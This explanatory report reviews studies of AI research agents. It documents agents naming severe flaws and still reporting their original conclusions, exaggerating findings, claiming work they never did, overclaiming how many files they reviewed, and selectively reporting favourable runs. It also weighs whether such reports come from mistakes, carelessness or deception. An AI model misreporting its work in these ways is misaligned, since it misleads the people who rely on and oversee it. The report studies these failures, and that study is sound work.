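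The plate was simulated, so the researchers knew the true values. In some tasks, the plate had a feature that the agents' simulator lacked, such as a glued joint or a conductivity that changed with temperature. The simulator could still fit the measurements closely. In one example, the best fit looked nearly perfect, but its conductivity was 12% too low. The differences between the fit and the measurements formed a pattern and reached about 25 times the measurement noise, which showed that the simulator was missing something.

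The table shows how often the stated ranges contained the true value when the simulator lacked some of the physics. A model that judges its uncertainty correctly would score about 95%.

| Model | Default setting | Median output tokens | With more reasoning | Median output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 20,800 | 98% | 98,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 3,300 | 100% | 19,200 |
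| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 3,500 | 97% | 47,200 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 2,700 | 89% | 86,100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 7,400 | 90% | 95,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 8,200 | 45% | 12,200 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 800 | 21% | 8,200 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 15,900 | 17% | 20,000 |

(Qwen3.8-27B, which Weston and colleagues tested only at its default setting, scored 38% with about 70,000 tokens.)

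Astra's estimates were typically off by about 0.2% and Opus's by about 17%, yet Astra's ranges were no wider than Opus's. Neither Astra nor Fable succeeded by giving wide ranges. On one sample, whose conductivity rose with temperature, the true value was 0.70. Opus heated the sample strongly in every experiment and reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Astra added experiments with gentler heating, in which the simulator was accurate, and reported 0.70, with a range of 0.68 to 0.72. Opus could have avoided the error with the data it had, because extending its own two fits to zero heating gives 0.71.

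Astra doubted a result that looked right on a sample with a glued joint. It noticed an unexpected temperature drop between two points inside the plate and estimated the conductivity from measurements outside that region. On control tasks where nothing was wrong, every model typically gave narrow, accurate ranges, so the better models were not simply distrusting everything.

Identifying the missing physics helped but wasn't always enough to produce a correct range. Opus identified it in 35% of these episodes, Astra in 66% and Fable in 89%. When Opus did identify it, its ranges contained the true value only 77% of the time. Astra's ranges contained the true value 82% of the time even when it didn't identify the missing physics, because it had often designed experiments that avoided the problem. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026)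 reports that agents operating a real microscope recognised that it was behaving abnormally, but attributed this to faults they had learned about earlier and did not find the actual cause.

Checking the agents' predictions would not have revealed the errors in the Livermore study. The agents had to predict a temperature that they weren't allowed to measure, and the current Claude models and Astra gave ranges that contained the true value in every episode with missing physics. An agent could therefore predict the temperature correctly from a wrong set of properties.

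Weston and colleagues then told the three Claude 5.5 models that the simulator might be wrong and that they should widen their ranges to allow for this. This made no difference. Telling them to find conditions where the simulator was accurate, as Astra had done, roughly halved the errors of Opus and Sonnet. But their ranges also narrowed, so the ranges contained the true value hardly more often than before.

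These three models benefited much more from extra reasoning. Opus identified the missing physics in 92% of episodes at its second-highest reasoning setting, where its ranges were almost as reliable as Fable's. At its highest setting, it still rarely ran the gentle experiments that Astra preferred, and it improved mostly by choosing more carefully which of its existing measurements to trust. But reasoning length alone can't explain the difference between models, because Qwen wrote more than Opus did at its second-highest setting and was still wrong in most cases.

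## Finding a flaw and reporting the result anyway

Better checks help an agent that misses flaws, but they do little for one that writes down a serious flaw and then reports its original conclusion.

### 800 research runs

The main evidence that agents find flaws and report the results anyway comes from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, which ran eight agents on each of the 100 tasks in its AutoResearchEval benchmark, making 800 runs. Each task was based on a published paper. The agent saw what the field had believed before that paper and which question was still open, but not the paper's method or results. Seventy tasks were open-ended, and 30 had a measurable target such as a published score. The agent had up to four hours to plan, search the literature, run experiments, analyse the results, write a report and review it.

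Six of the eight agents used Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 or one of four Chinese models. The other two were Codex with GPT-5-mini and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

Experts read complete runs and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. A judging agent running Claude Opus 5 then labelled all 800 runs. It could open each run's code, data and logs and repeat short calculations. On the 50 runs that three experts had also labelled, 85.4% of the judge's labels were correct and it found 80.7% of the failures. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.75 between the judge and the experts and 0.85 among the experts.

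The judge recorded 12,712 failures, about 16 per run. The table gives some of the patterns.

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Named a severe flaw in the self-review but didn't correct it | 82.5% |
| Exaggerated the findings or concealed negative results | 78.1% |
| Drew a conclusion that the method didn't support | 77.5% |
| Missed a fatal flaw in the final check | 62.8% |
| Acknowledged contrary evidence in the analysis but ignored it in the conclusion | 60.8% |
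| Code errors or numerical instability | 25.8% |
| Broken or missing output files | 25.1% |

Engineering faults such as the last two made up only 7.9% of the recorded failures, because the judge recorded so many failures of other kinds. Each of those two faults still appeared in about a quarter of runs.

Agents named a severe flaw without correcting it in 660 of 800 runs, and they missed a fatal one in 502. At least 362 runs must therefore have had both problems, so an agent that correctly identifies one flaw in its own work may still miss another.

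### A broken baseline in the abstract

In one task, an agent tested whether a simple, interpretable model could forecast the load on a building's heating and cooling system better than a deep neural network. The agent did much of the work properly. It downloaded real energy data, split them in time order and scaled them using only the training period, so no future information leaked into the forecasts. It then compared two generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate effect for each input, with an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. The smaller GAM beat the LSTM by 22.4%.

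But the LSTM had barely learned anything. Its *R*² was 0.076, where

*R*² = 1 − (the model's squared error) / (the squared error from always predicting the mean).

The LSTM's squared error was only 7.6% lower than a constant forecast's. The agent itself noted that reductions above 60% are typical.

The GAM may not have been good either. If the 22.4% refers to root-mean-square error on the same data, the GAM's *R*² was 1 − 0.776² × 0.924, or about 0.44. A network with an *R*² of 0.6 would have had an error about 15% lower, so a working baseline could have beaten the GAM.

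In its review, the agent wrote that the baseline was "almost certainly broken" and the headline finding "therefore uninterpretable". It could have retrained the LSTM or added a persistence forecast, which assumes the load stays the same and takes about one line of code, but it did neither. Its abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure.

Claude Opus 4.8 did something similar in a chemistry run. It reported an energy difference of about 2.0 kcal/mol between two mirror-image forms, compared with exactly 0 in a control. In its review, it noted that the control used identical sets of structures for both forms, so the result had to be 0 whatever the chemistry. It also noted that single energies varied by about 9 kcal/mol and that one random seed gave the wrong sign. It still called the difference "robust" in its conclusion, and the benchmark's automatic scoring gave the run full marks.

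Another agent identified its main problem but worked on something else. Its overall score was the mean of six sub-task scores, and the agent recognised that one of these, −12.1, was greatly lowering the mean. After one failed attempt to improve it, the agent decided that the data were too limited and raised a different sub-task's score from 0.38 to 0.79. This added only 0.07 to the mean, as much as a 3–4% improvement on the worst sub-task would have done. The agent may have been right about the data, but earlier attempts had raised the worst score from −56.5, so it had some reason to keep trying.

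### What the 82.5% measures

Let *d* be the share of runs in which an agent names a severe flaw in its review, and *a* the share of those in which it then deals with every such flaw. The pattern's rate is

*d*(1 − *a*).

Since *d* can't be more than 1, a rate of 82.5% means *a* is at most 17.5%. So if the labels are right, agents rarely dealt with all the severe flaws they named.

The rate is harder to interpret when comparing agents, because an agent that notices no flaws would score 0%. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest rate, at 60%, while the others ranged from 82% to 92%. Gemini may have corrected more of the flaws it named, or it may have named fewer. The judge found superficial self-reviews in 54% of Gemini's runs, compared with 18% of Opus 4.8's, which suggests that Gemini named fewer. But GPT-5-mini's self-reviews were superficial in 60% of runs, and its rate was still 87%.

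The figure also leaves out flaws that agents fixed before the review. One agent measured 14.67 seconds per training step and recognised that this included one-off start-up time. It measured again and got 0.10 seconds, then tested the complete process on real data and settled on 0.22. (That run still delivered nothing, because the agent ended its session before the training finished.)

Under the benchmark's instructions, each agent had to reread its finished report as a sceptical reviewer, name the single weakest point and append the critique, so it was very likely to name a flaw. The instructions didn't require it to revise the report afterwards. Every report has a weakest point, so it matters a great deal whether the judge considered the flaw severe. But the agent was also supposed to hedge its conclusion honestly if the evidence was weak, so an agent that found a severe flaw and left its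 conclusion unqualified had ignored that instruction.

The judge's instructions may also have raised the count. A normal analysis had to list at least 28 problems, three of them in the self-review. If it fell short, the judge had to start again and find at least five more than before. Under another rule, a flaw that an agent named but didn't correct counted as a problem, however perceptive the diagnosis. The judge didn't have to assign any particular pattern, but these rules did little to encourage it to give agents the benefit of the doubt.

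The judge's accuracy on this pattern is unknown. The researchers report its agreement with experts only for all patterns combined, and they are less confident in the group that includes this one, because its labels depend on judgements about an agent's reasoning. If the judge was as accurate here as on average, its misses and false labels would roughly cancel out, and the corrected rate would be about 87% (0.825 × 0.854 / 0.807). But it could easily have been less accurate, so the exact percentage is doubtful. The quoted reviews still leave little doubt that agents find flaws and report the results anyway.

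### A missing ability or a missing rule

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* attributes the failures to a missing "metacognitive loop", meaning the ability to check one's output, revise it when it fails that check, and question the approach behind it. The researchers trace this deficit to the models because all eight agents showed the same patterns. But they ran each model in only one software set-up, so they can't fully separate the model's contribution from the software's. The agents were also told to append a critique but not required to revise their work, which could have produced the same behaviour in all of them.

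The researchers acknowledge that nothing in the system required the report to change in response to the review. They suggest that software could reject a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim, but they didn't test this. If such a rule removed most of the failures, it would be misleading to say that the models can't revise, because they would be able to but would do so only when required.

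Ríos-García and colleagues provide some support for attributing this failure to the models. In their analysis of what predicts an agent's success, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the scaffold (the software loop around the model) for 1.5%. But they compared only two scaffolds, and didn't use either to test what happens when an agent has to revise. Their figures also measure success on tasks, not whether an agent acts on a known flaw.

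Models can fail to act on what they know even in much simpler tasks. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) asked Gemma 2 27B, a small and now old model, to calculate which option a standard exploration rule favoured and then choose it. The model calculated correctly 89% of the time but didn't reliably act on the result. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, likewise attribute some failures in simple grid worlds to how agents turn information into action, not to a lack of information.

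Training can narrow this kind of gap. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) measured how often models recognised that they needed a tool but failed to act correctly, and how often the reverse happened. The first was more common by 42.6 percentage points in an ordinary Qwen3 model, but by only 2.0 points in a version that reasons before it answers. However, calling a tool is far easier than redoing an experiment, and most of the AutoResearchEval agents left flaws uncorrected even though they used capable recent models.

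An agent may also keep a conclusion because it held that view before seeing the data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested whether agents' answers changed when researchers reversed the evidence in biological data. The agents responded more to the reversal when the researchers hid the gene names, which suggests that prior knowledge had been overriding evidence they could analyse. A rule that forced agents to revise might not help much, because an agent could defend its old conclusion in new words.

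A direct test would run the same models on the same tasks under three conditions: the original instructions, an added instruction to revise, and software that sends the report back until the agent has dealt with the flaw. (*MIRA* (2026) found that this kind of software made more reports meet their formal requirements, which is easier than making the science sound.) The test would also need to include sound experiments, because an agent that has to act on every criticism could spoil a good result.

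In AutoResearchEval, the judge found only three runs in which an agent's review invented a flaw, which suggests that this risk is small. But invented flaws could be more common than that, because a judge told to look for problems may readily agree with an agent that criticises itself.

### Six days on two unpublished questions

The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had much more time to respond to criticism. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model calls for each. One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into traits that researchers control by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference.

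Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, so the scores could be somewhat harsh. But in the agents' own reviews, a subagent that saw only the finished PDF of each draft never recommended acceptance either.

These self-reviews found many of the faults that human experts later raised. In the tabular study, the agent tested several signals inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that such signals offered no advantage. The human reviewer called this "a huge leap". The agent's final self-review had already objected that failure with "six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage".

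The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The reviews listed the most serious objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Both agents also relied too much on the most lenient of three outside review tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The self-reviews may have been less discerning than they look, though, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right every time.

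The agents did act on some problems, and they could revise a conclusion when a specific result contradicted it. In the tabular study, a test on a second model seemed to reverse the main finding, so the agent checked the statistics and found an error. In the personality study, a fair comparison with a rival method overturned the main claim, and the agent conceded in the final paper that its method was no better. The main agents also caught all five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented a result.

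The agents didn't restart projects that weren't working. The tabular agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of trying a fundamentally different approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. It could have given the problem to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but agents rarely used subagents this way. The instructions may partly explain this, because they required a paper and gave the agent no option to report that it had failed.

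The researchers repeated the tabular study with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Whenever this agent stopped early, the software had another copy of the model review the paper and sent the review back to the agent. This came fairly close to forcing the agent to respond to the review, and the reviews still recommended rejection. But it was a weak test, because the agent had spent most of its money on testing hypotheses and could afford only a couple of rounds of writing.

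Agents responded better in Fujimura (2026), *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*. GPT-6.1 Sol carried out five studies on questions it chose itself. Claude Opus 5.5 then reran each study's verification steps from the run record and wrote numbered findings, and GPT-6.1 Sol had two hours to respond. Opus found problems of interpretation in the first drafts, and GPT-6.1 Sol fixed them.

This is the closest existing evidence that an agent will correct its interpretation of a result when a review requires a response, but it is thin. Fujimura had no comparison runs without the required response, and Opus didn't review the final versions, so some of the fixes may have failed. The agent was also newer than those in the other two studies, and its critic was a different model that had checked the results itself. Any of these differences could explain the better response.

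The kind of criticism probably matters as well. An agent can often fix a problem of interpretation by rewriting the claim, but the two rejected papers needed better data and new ideas. A rule that forces revision would therefore probably work best on well-defined faults that are easy to fix, like the broken LSTM. If the agent has no way to fix the fault, it might satisfy the rule by adding another caveat.

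### When disclosure is enough

Scientists regularly publish work with known flaws because data are missing, equipment is limited or money runs out. Disclosing a flaw is enough if the researcher can't reasonably fix it and the main claim still holds once the reader knows about it. The agent in the load-forecasting run could reasonably have fixed its flaw, and its main claim didn't hold once the reader knew about it.

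| Response to the broken LSTM | Cost | What the abstract could then report |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain it | Another training run | How the GAM compares with a working LSTM |
| Add a persistence forecast | About one line of code | Whether the GAM beats a trivial forecast |
| Change only the claim | One sentence | That the GAM beat a network that hadn't trained properly |
| Mention the flaw only in the review (what the agent did) | Nothing | A misleading 22.4% advantage |

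Changing only the claim would have been honest, but the study would then have had almost nothing to report.

The right response to a flaw depends on whether the agent can still fix it. In the earlier example of the dropped answers, suppose the agent reports 74% and notes that it excluded 200 unparsed responses. The note is accurate, but the headline still suggests a 13-point gain over the baseline's 61%. If the agent has the raw outputs, it should read them and rescore the method. If the outputs are gone, it should report a range from 59.2% to 79.2%. That range includes the baseline's score, so the agent should drop its claim of an improvement.

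An agent should also disclose a flaw that could overturn its main claim next to that claim. If the warning appears only in a final review section, someone who reads only the abstract will miss it, and so will another agent that builds its next experiment on the verdict alone.

Some flaws leave nothing worth reporting, even when the agent discloses them. In one AutoResearchEval run, Claude Sonnet 5 simulated 400 farmers to compare private buyers with cooperatives. It set payment reliability at 0.72 for private buyers and 0.9 for cooperatives, then found that the private system included fewer farmers. It acknowledged in its review that its own assumptions had produced the gap. The judge labelled this run and 61 others "honest-but-hollow".

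The human experts in the six-day study treated honesty the same way. The reviewer of the tabular paper praised its thorough account of its limitations but gave it the lowest possible score for quality, because its main conclusion didn't follow from the experiments. The reviewer of the personality paper complained that heavy hedging made it hard to tell what the agent had done and found. An agent that answers every criticism with another caveat can therefore make a serious flaw harder to see.

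## Reports that do not match the runs

An agent's report can also contradict its own run record. Most of the agents that reported flawed results had written the flaw down somewhere, so an attentive reader could find it. But if an agent writes that it used ten random seeds and the logs contain nine, a reader can't detect the discrepancy from the paper alone.

### Follow-ups to fifteen papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents' papers match their work. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions each had to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15 with no time limit and produced 135 submissions, each with a paper, code and logs.

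The agents had good reason to compare their papers with their runs. Their instructions required every number in the paper to match an entry in the logs. When an agent ended its session, the software restarted it and had it assess its own work. This repeated up to five times, or until the agent judged the submission complete.

GPT-6 Astra then graded each submission four times against a long list of criteria. No submission met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, which tests whether the paper describes the work truthfully.

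| Agent | Submissions that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Integrity criteria met | Submissions that claimed work never done |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 64.6% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 12 |
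| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 11 |

The check is strict, because missing one criterion fails the whole submission. Each submission had about 18 integrity criteria, so an agent that met each one 90% of the time, independently, would pass only 15% of the time (0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.15). Opus 5.5's low pass rate is therefore compatible with mostly truthful papers. But strictness doesn't explain why six agents had no passes, because none of their 90 submissions would have passed even if the check had required only 90% of the criteria.

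The most common failure, found in 90 submissions, was a mismatch between the paper and the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had never done. Outright faking was rare. Only two submissions had made-up results typed into the code. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the judge's reasons and found that many papers described something close to the real work. One claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten seeds when the agent had run nine.

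MLR-Bench (2025), an older benchmark of machine-learning research, found fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of the cases inspected, according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues. The average failure rate in *Into the Unknown* was 84%, but the two benchmarks used different tasks and criteria, so the similar rates don't show that agents have failed to improve. Failure rates in *Into the Unknown* also differed greatly between the newest agents and the rest, with GPT-6 Astra at only 27%.

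### Checks that confirmed unfinished work

Lee and colleagues also audited the full records of 64 runs to see how agents had checked their work. In 58 of them, they found "lenient self-verification", which means that the agent took a limited check as proof of something broader or accepted a result despite contrary evidence. All six exceptions were runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 12 runs in the audit. (The text describes the audit as covering all nine agents, but the published list has only seven and leaves out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.)

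A model searched the records for three behaviours that the researchers had chosen in advance, and three researchers then checked its findings. They initially disagreed about 36 of the 192 labels, so the exact count depends partly on judgement.

In one of these runs, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, 6 and 7, but the launch script included them only at setting 7. Fable then wrote a program to check whether all the experiments had finished, using the list of experiments in that script. The program worked as written and reported "41/41" complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

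The program had the same gap as the schedule, much as an agent's own test can contain the same mistake as the code it checks. Fable kept relying on the program in later reviews, so several rounds of checking failed to catch the error.

Other checks covered a paper's form but not its content. On a chemistry problem, Claude Opus 4.8 declared its paper "verified end to end". It then searched the text for compilation errors, placeholders and outdated phrases, and found none. More than 300 steps later, it noticed that a table listed 17 input features, not the 27 stated in the paper. When it read the finished text in full, it found nine errors that its keyword searches had missed.

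In another run, Opus 4.8 misreported a number it had already counted correctly. The task called for ten random seeds per method. The agent ran one baseline, a fixed grid, only once, which was harmless because a grid gives the same result every time. Its count of the log files showed one grid run, but it then wrote in its record of attempts that every main method, including the grid, had ten seeds.

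### Real numbers in the wrong place

An agent may invent a number or copy a real result into the wrong place. To find out which is more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 *Into the Unknown* submissions against the agents' files. They set aside 45 that weren't results, such as chosen settings, which left 211.

Of these, 158 matched a recorded result for the quantity the paper described. Another 47 appeared in the files only as results for something else, such as a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 had no source. After weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers, the researchers estimated that 81% of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but as results for something else. Their weighted figures imply that roughly a quarter to a third of all reported results lacked proper support.

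Some of the errors look like ordinary slips. One paper reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as its new method's score. Another reported the result from a single seed as the average of three.

The 81% doesn't show that invented numbers are rare, because the files contain so many numbers that an invented one would often match something by chance. When the researchers shifted reported values slightly to make them wrong, about 88% of the shifted values still appeared somewhere in the files. In one labelled case, a paper's reported circuit overhead of 1.57 matched a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds, so the agent may have made the overhead up.

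The recurring patterns are better evidence of misplaced results, because a number that matched by chance would be unlikely to match the baseline's score on the same measure. The six numbers without a source do not prove that an agent made them up, since it may have calculated a value without saving it or quoted one from another paper.

### Tracing a number to its run

Because so many wrong numbers appear somewhere in the files, a useful check has to establish what a matching value describes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that does this without a language model. For each reported number, it finds the values in the result files that round to it. It then compares the set of words around the number in the paper, *C*, with the set of words that label the value in the file, *E*:

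score = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|).

The numerator is the number of shared words, and |*C* ∪ *E*| is the number of distinct words in the two sets combined. If the paper's context has nine words, the file's label has four and they share three, there are ten distinct words and the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or about 0.32.

The program repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number. It certifies the number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score. One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits, and a file contained 0.87487 under almost the same name. This match scored 0.38, so the program certified the number. Another paper's 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify it.

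The table compares this program with two alternatives on the 211 labelled results. A method flags a number when it fails to confirm it.

| Method | Unsupported numbers flagged | Supported numbers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the number anywhere in the files | 6% | 0% |
| Ask Claude Opus 5.5, given the best matches | 64% | 5% |
| Provenance checker | 87% | 51% |

The checker's approval is fairly reliable, since 78 of the 85 numbers it certified had proper support. Its flags are much less informative, because it flagged half of the supported numbers in the labelled sample. That share is probably nearer two-thirds in whole papers, because the sample contained extra certified numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore suggest having a person check uncertified numbers instead of treating them as false.

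Certification also does not show that the experiment was sound. In the earlier example of the dropped answers, the script would save 74.0% to a file under the new method's name. The checker could correctly trace the reported 74.0% to that file, although the true score was 59.2%.

The checker examined 99 submissions. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers reported by GPT-6 Astra, 63% of those reported by GPT-5.6 Sol, and 8–17% of those reported by each of the other agents. It certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers, although the judge had rated Opus 5.5's integrity almost as highly as Sol's. The judge applied only two or three traceability criteria per submission, so it may have checked mainly the headline numbers.

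But part of the gap must come from how clearly the agents label their results, so these percentages don't measure honesty directly. In the labelled sample, the checker certified only about half of the supported numbers, and it could hardly reach 76% for Astra unless it was better at matching Astra's files. The Astra figure also rests on only four submissions.

### A judge that also took the test

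GPT-6 Astra judged all the submissions, including its own, which ranked first. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, another of the tested models, regrade 30 of the submissions. Opus passed 12 of the 30 on integrity, while Astra had passed 6. The two disagreed on eight submissions, seven of which Opus passed and Astra failed.

The pass rate therefore depends heavily on the judge, but both judges ranked the developers in the same order. Opus found failures on 1.3% of the integrity criteria for OpenAI's agents, 8.1% for Anthropic's and 23.9% for those with open weights. Astra's figures were 3.5%, 16.7% and 27.6%. Astra's self-preference is unlikely to explain OpenAI's lead, because a competitor's model also found it.

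Opus was more lenient than Astra towards all three groups, and most lenient towards Anthropic's agents. That could be favouritism, but the sample is too small to tell. Nobody has checked which judge was right where they disagreed.

Lee and colleagues compared the judge's assessments with those of the scientists who had set the problems, and they matched in all 41 cases on whether a paper had met its goal. This supports the finding that the papers fell short scientifically. It supports the integrity verdicts less strongly, because the scientists assessed the papers but did not audit the runs behind them.

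### Claiming to have finished

False claims are easier to measure on a simpler task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service. Each collection fitted within the model's context window, and the prompt asked the agent to describe the scope of its review. An agent overclaimed if its final response reported work that its transcript showed it hadn't done.

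The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). In 409 of those 774 runs (53%), the agent claimed to have read everything. In another 213 (28%), it didn't mention the gap. It admitted that the review was incomplete in only 152 (20%).

The models' reports were misleading in different ways. Claude Opus 5 disclosed the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews, the highest share of any model, and overclaimed in the other 36. Grok 4.6 overclaimed in 8 of 82 but did not mention the gap in 54. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the better agents in *Into the Unknown*, disclosed the gap in 3 of 59.

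These claims can hide real problems. The researchers planted defects in the files, and agents that overclaimed missed 58% of them, while agents that opened every file missed 32%. Requiring agents to delegate work to subagents improved coverage, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

The rates probably don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the collections to require thorough reading, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming. The tasks also involved reading files rather than running experiments.

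Models do better in developers' own tests. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model summarises a prepared coding session that includes failed tests and unfinished features. The summary was dishonest 65.2% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to a company blog's analysis of Anthropic's report on Fable 5 (Digital Applied, 2026). Yet Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 each claimed work they hadn't done in 9 of 15 *Into the Unknown* submissions, and Fable 5 overclaimed in 39 of its 53 incomplete file reviews.

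These figures could all be right, because the tests differ. The summarising model has little to do besides summarise a session that already contains the failures. A research agent writes its report after hours of its own work, and much of the evidence may be in files it hasn't opened for a long time. Self-attribution bias could add to the difference. A low rate on the summary test is therefore weak evidence about research papers.

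Newer models may have improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it has completed a task. Neither *Into the Unknown* nor the file-review study tested that model.

### Choices that never reach the paper

A paper can also mislead by leaving out how the agent obtained a result. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on a task invented so that the systems couldn't rely on remembered results. The task was to develop a method for classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule.

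Both systems occasionally made their own synthetic data or used only part of the data provided, and their papers didn't mention it. A reader would assume that the score came from the full dataset. Neither system trained on the test data, but both were more likely to report experiments with strong test scores, even when the training or validation results were weak, so the published scores benefited from luck.

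The models writing these papers may not have hidden anything deliberately, because the selection was built into the software. A model can accurately describe the experiment it receives and still produce a misleading paper if the rejected experiments go unmentioned. Logs help expose such choices. An automated auditor classified papers correctly 51% of the time from the text alone, about the same as chance, and 74% with the logs and code. Both systems are old, but current agents' papers can leave out the same information.

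### Mistake, carelessness or deception

A false statement in a report could come from an unnoticed mistake, careless reporting or knowingly misstating what happened. The statement looks the same in each case, so telling them apart requires evidence about what the agent had seen and how it responds to questions or changed conditions. The tests in this table are suggestions, and none of these studies ran them.

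| Explanation | What the agent had seen | A test that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed mistake | Nothing that contradicted the claim | The agent repeats the claim when asked, and withdraws it when shown the record |
| Careless report | The right information, which it didn't consult or use when writing | The error disappears when the agent has to look up each claim before writing it |
| Knowing misstatement | The right information, and it recognised the conflict | Its reasoning states the truth before the report denies it, or it misstates less when it expects someone to read the logs |

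Fable's "41/41" is consistent with an unnoticed mistake. Fable built its program carelessly, but its later report matched the program's output, which showed everything as complete. Opus 4.8's claim about ten seeds looks more like careless reporting, since the correct count had appeared shortly before. Opus 4.8 gained little from the claim, and it could have explained why a single grid run was enough.

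The agent's own context contradicted its overclaims in the file reviews, so they can't be entirely unnoticed mistakes in the same sense. But information can be in a model's context without affecting what it writes. Smyth and colleagues deliberately chose a definition that doesn't require judging intent, so their figures can't be used to separate carelessness from deception.

They suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, whether or not the agent did the work. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its older model o3, and responded by training models to admit failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 94% of their incomplete file reviews. Rewarding reports that look successful could produce either carelessness or deception, so the explanation, even if right, doesn't establish whether the models intended to mislead.

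There is some evidence that agents knowingly leave relevant facts out of their reports. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a study by Epoch AI, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert things it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. This shows that a current model can knowingly misstate facts when told to, but not that it does so unprompted in research.

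The direction of the errors would also help explain them, because random copying mistakes should make results look worse about as often as better. The claims of 400 training rounds and ten seeds both overstate the work, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues didn't count how many errors favoured the agent. Even a consistent bias wouldn't prove deception, because an agent that writes from its original plan will overstate its work whenever it falls short of the plan.

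Alfaqeeh and colleagues propose that agents insert numbers directly from the result files instead of retyping them, and they expect this to remove most misplaced values. It would also partly test whether carelessness explains the errors. But an agent can insert a number from the wrong run just as easily, and some false claims contain no numbers, such as one paper's statement that every condition had used an "identical schedule".

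## Announced discoveries that turned out to be false

Most of these errors appeared only in benchmarks, but some were announced to the public as discoveries. On 20 February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI published a system that wrote code for graphics processors, some of it supposedly 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. By 24 February, the company had admitted that some of the results came from a flaw in its tests.

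### The AI CUDA Engineer

A kernel is a small program that runs one operation on a graphics processor (GPU), such as multiplying two matrices. Most machine-learning researchers use the kernels that come with PyTorch, a standard software library, but programmers can write faster ones for a particular job in CUDA, a platform from the chip company Nvidia. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) used language models to write CUDA kernels. In each round, the models proposed four kernels, and the system tested and timed them. It then showed the models up to five correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, before the next round.

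The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks in KernelBench, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those 186. Attention focused on the largest speed-ups that Lange and colleagues claimed on their project page, which were up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another.

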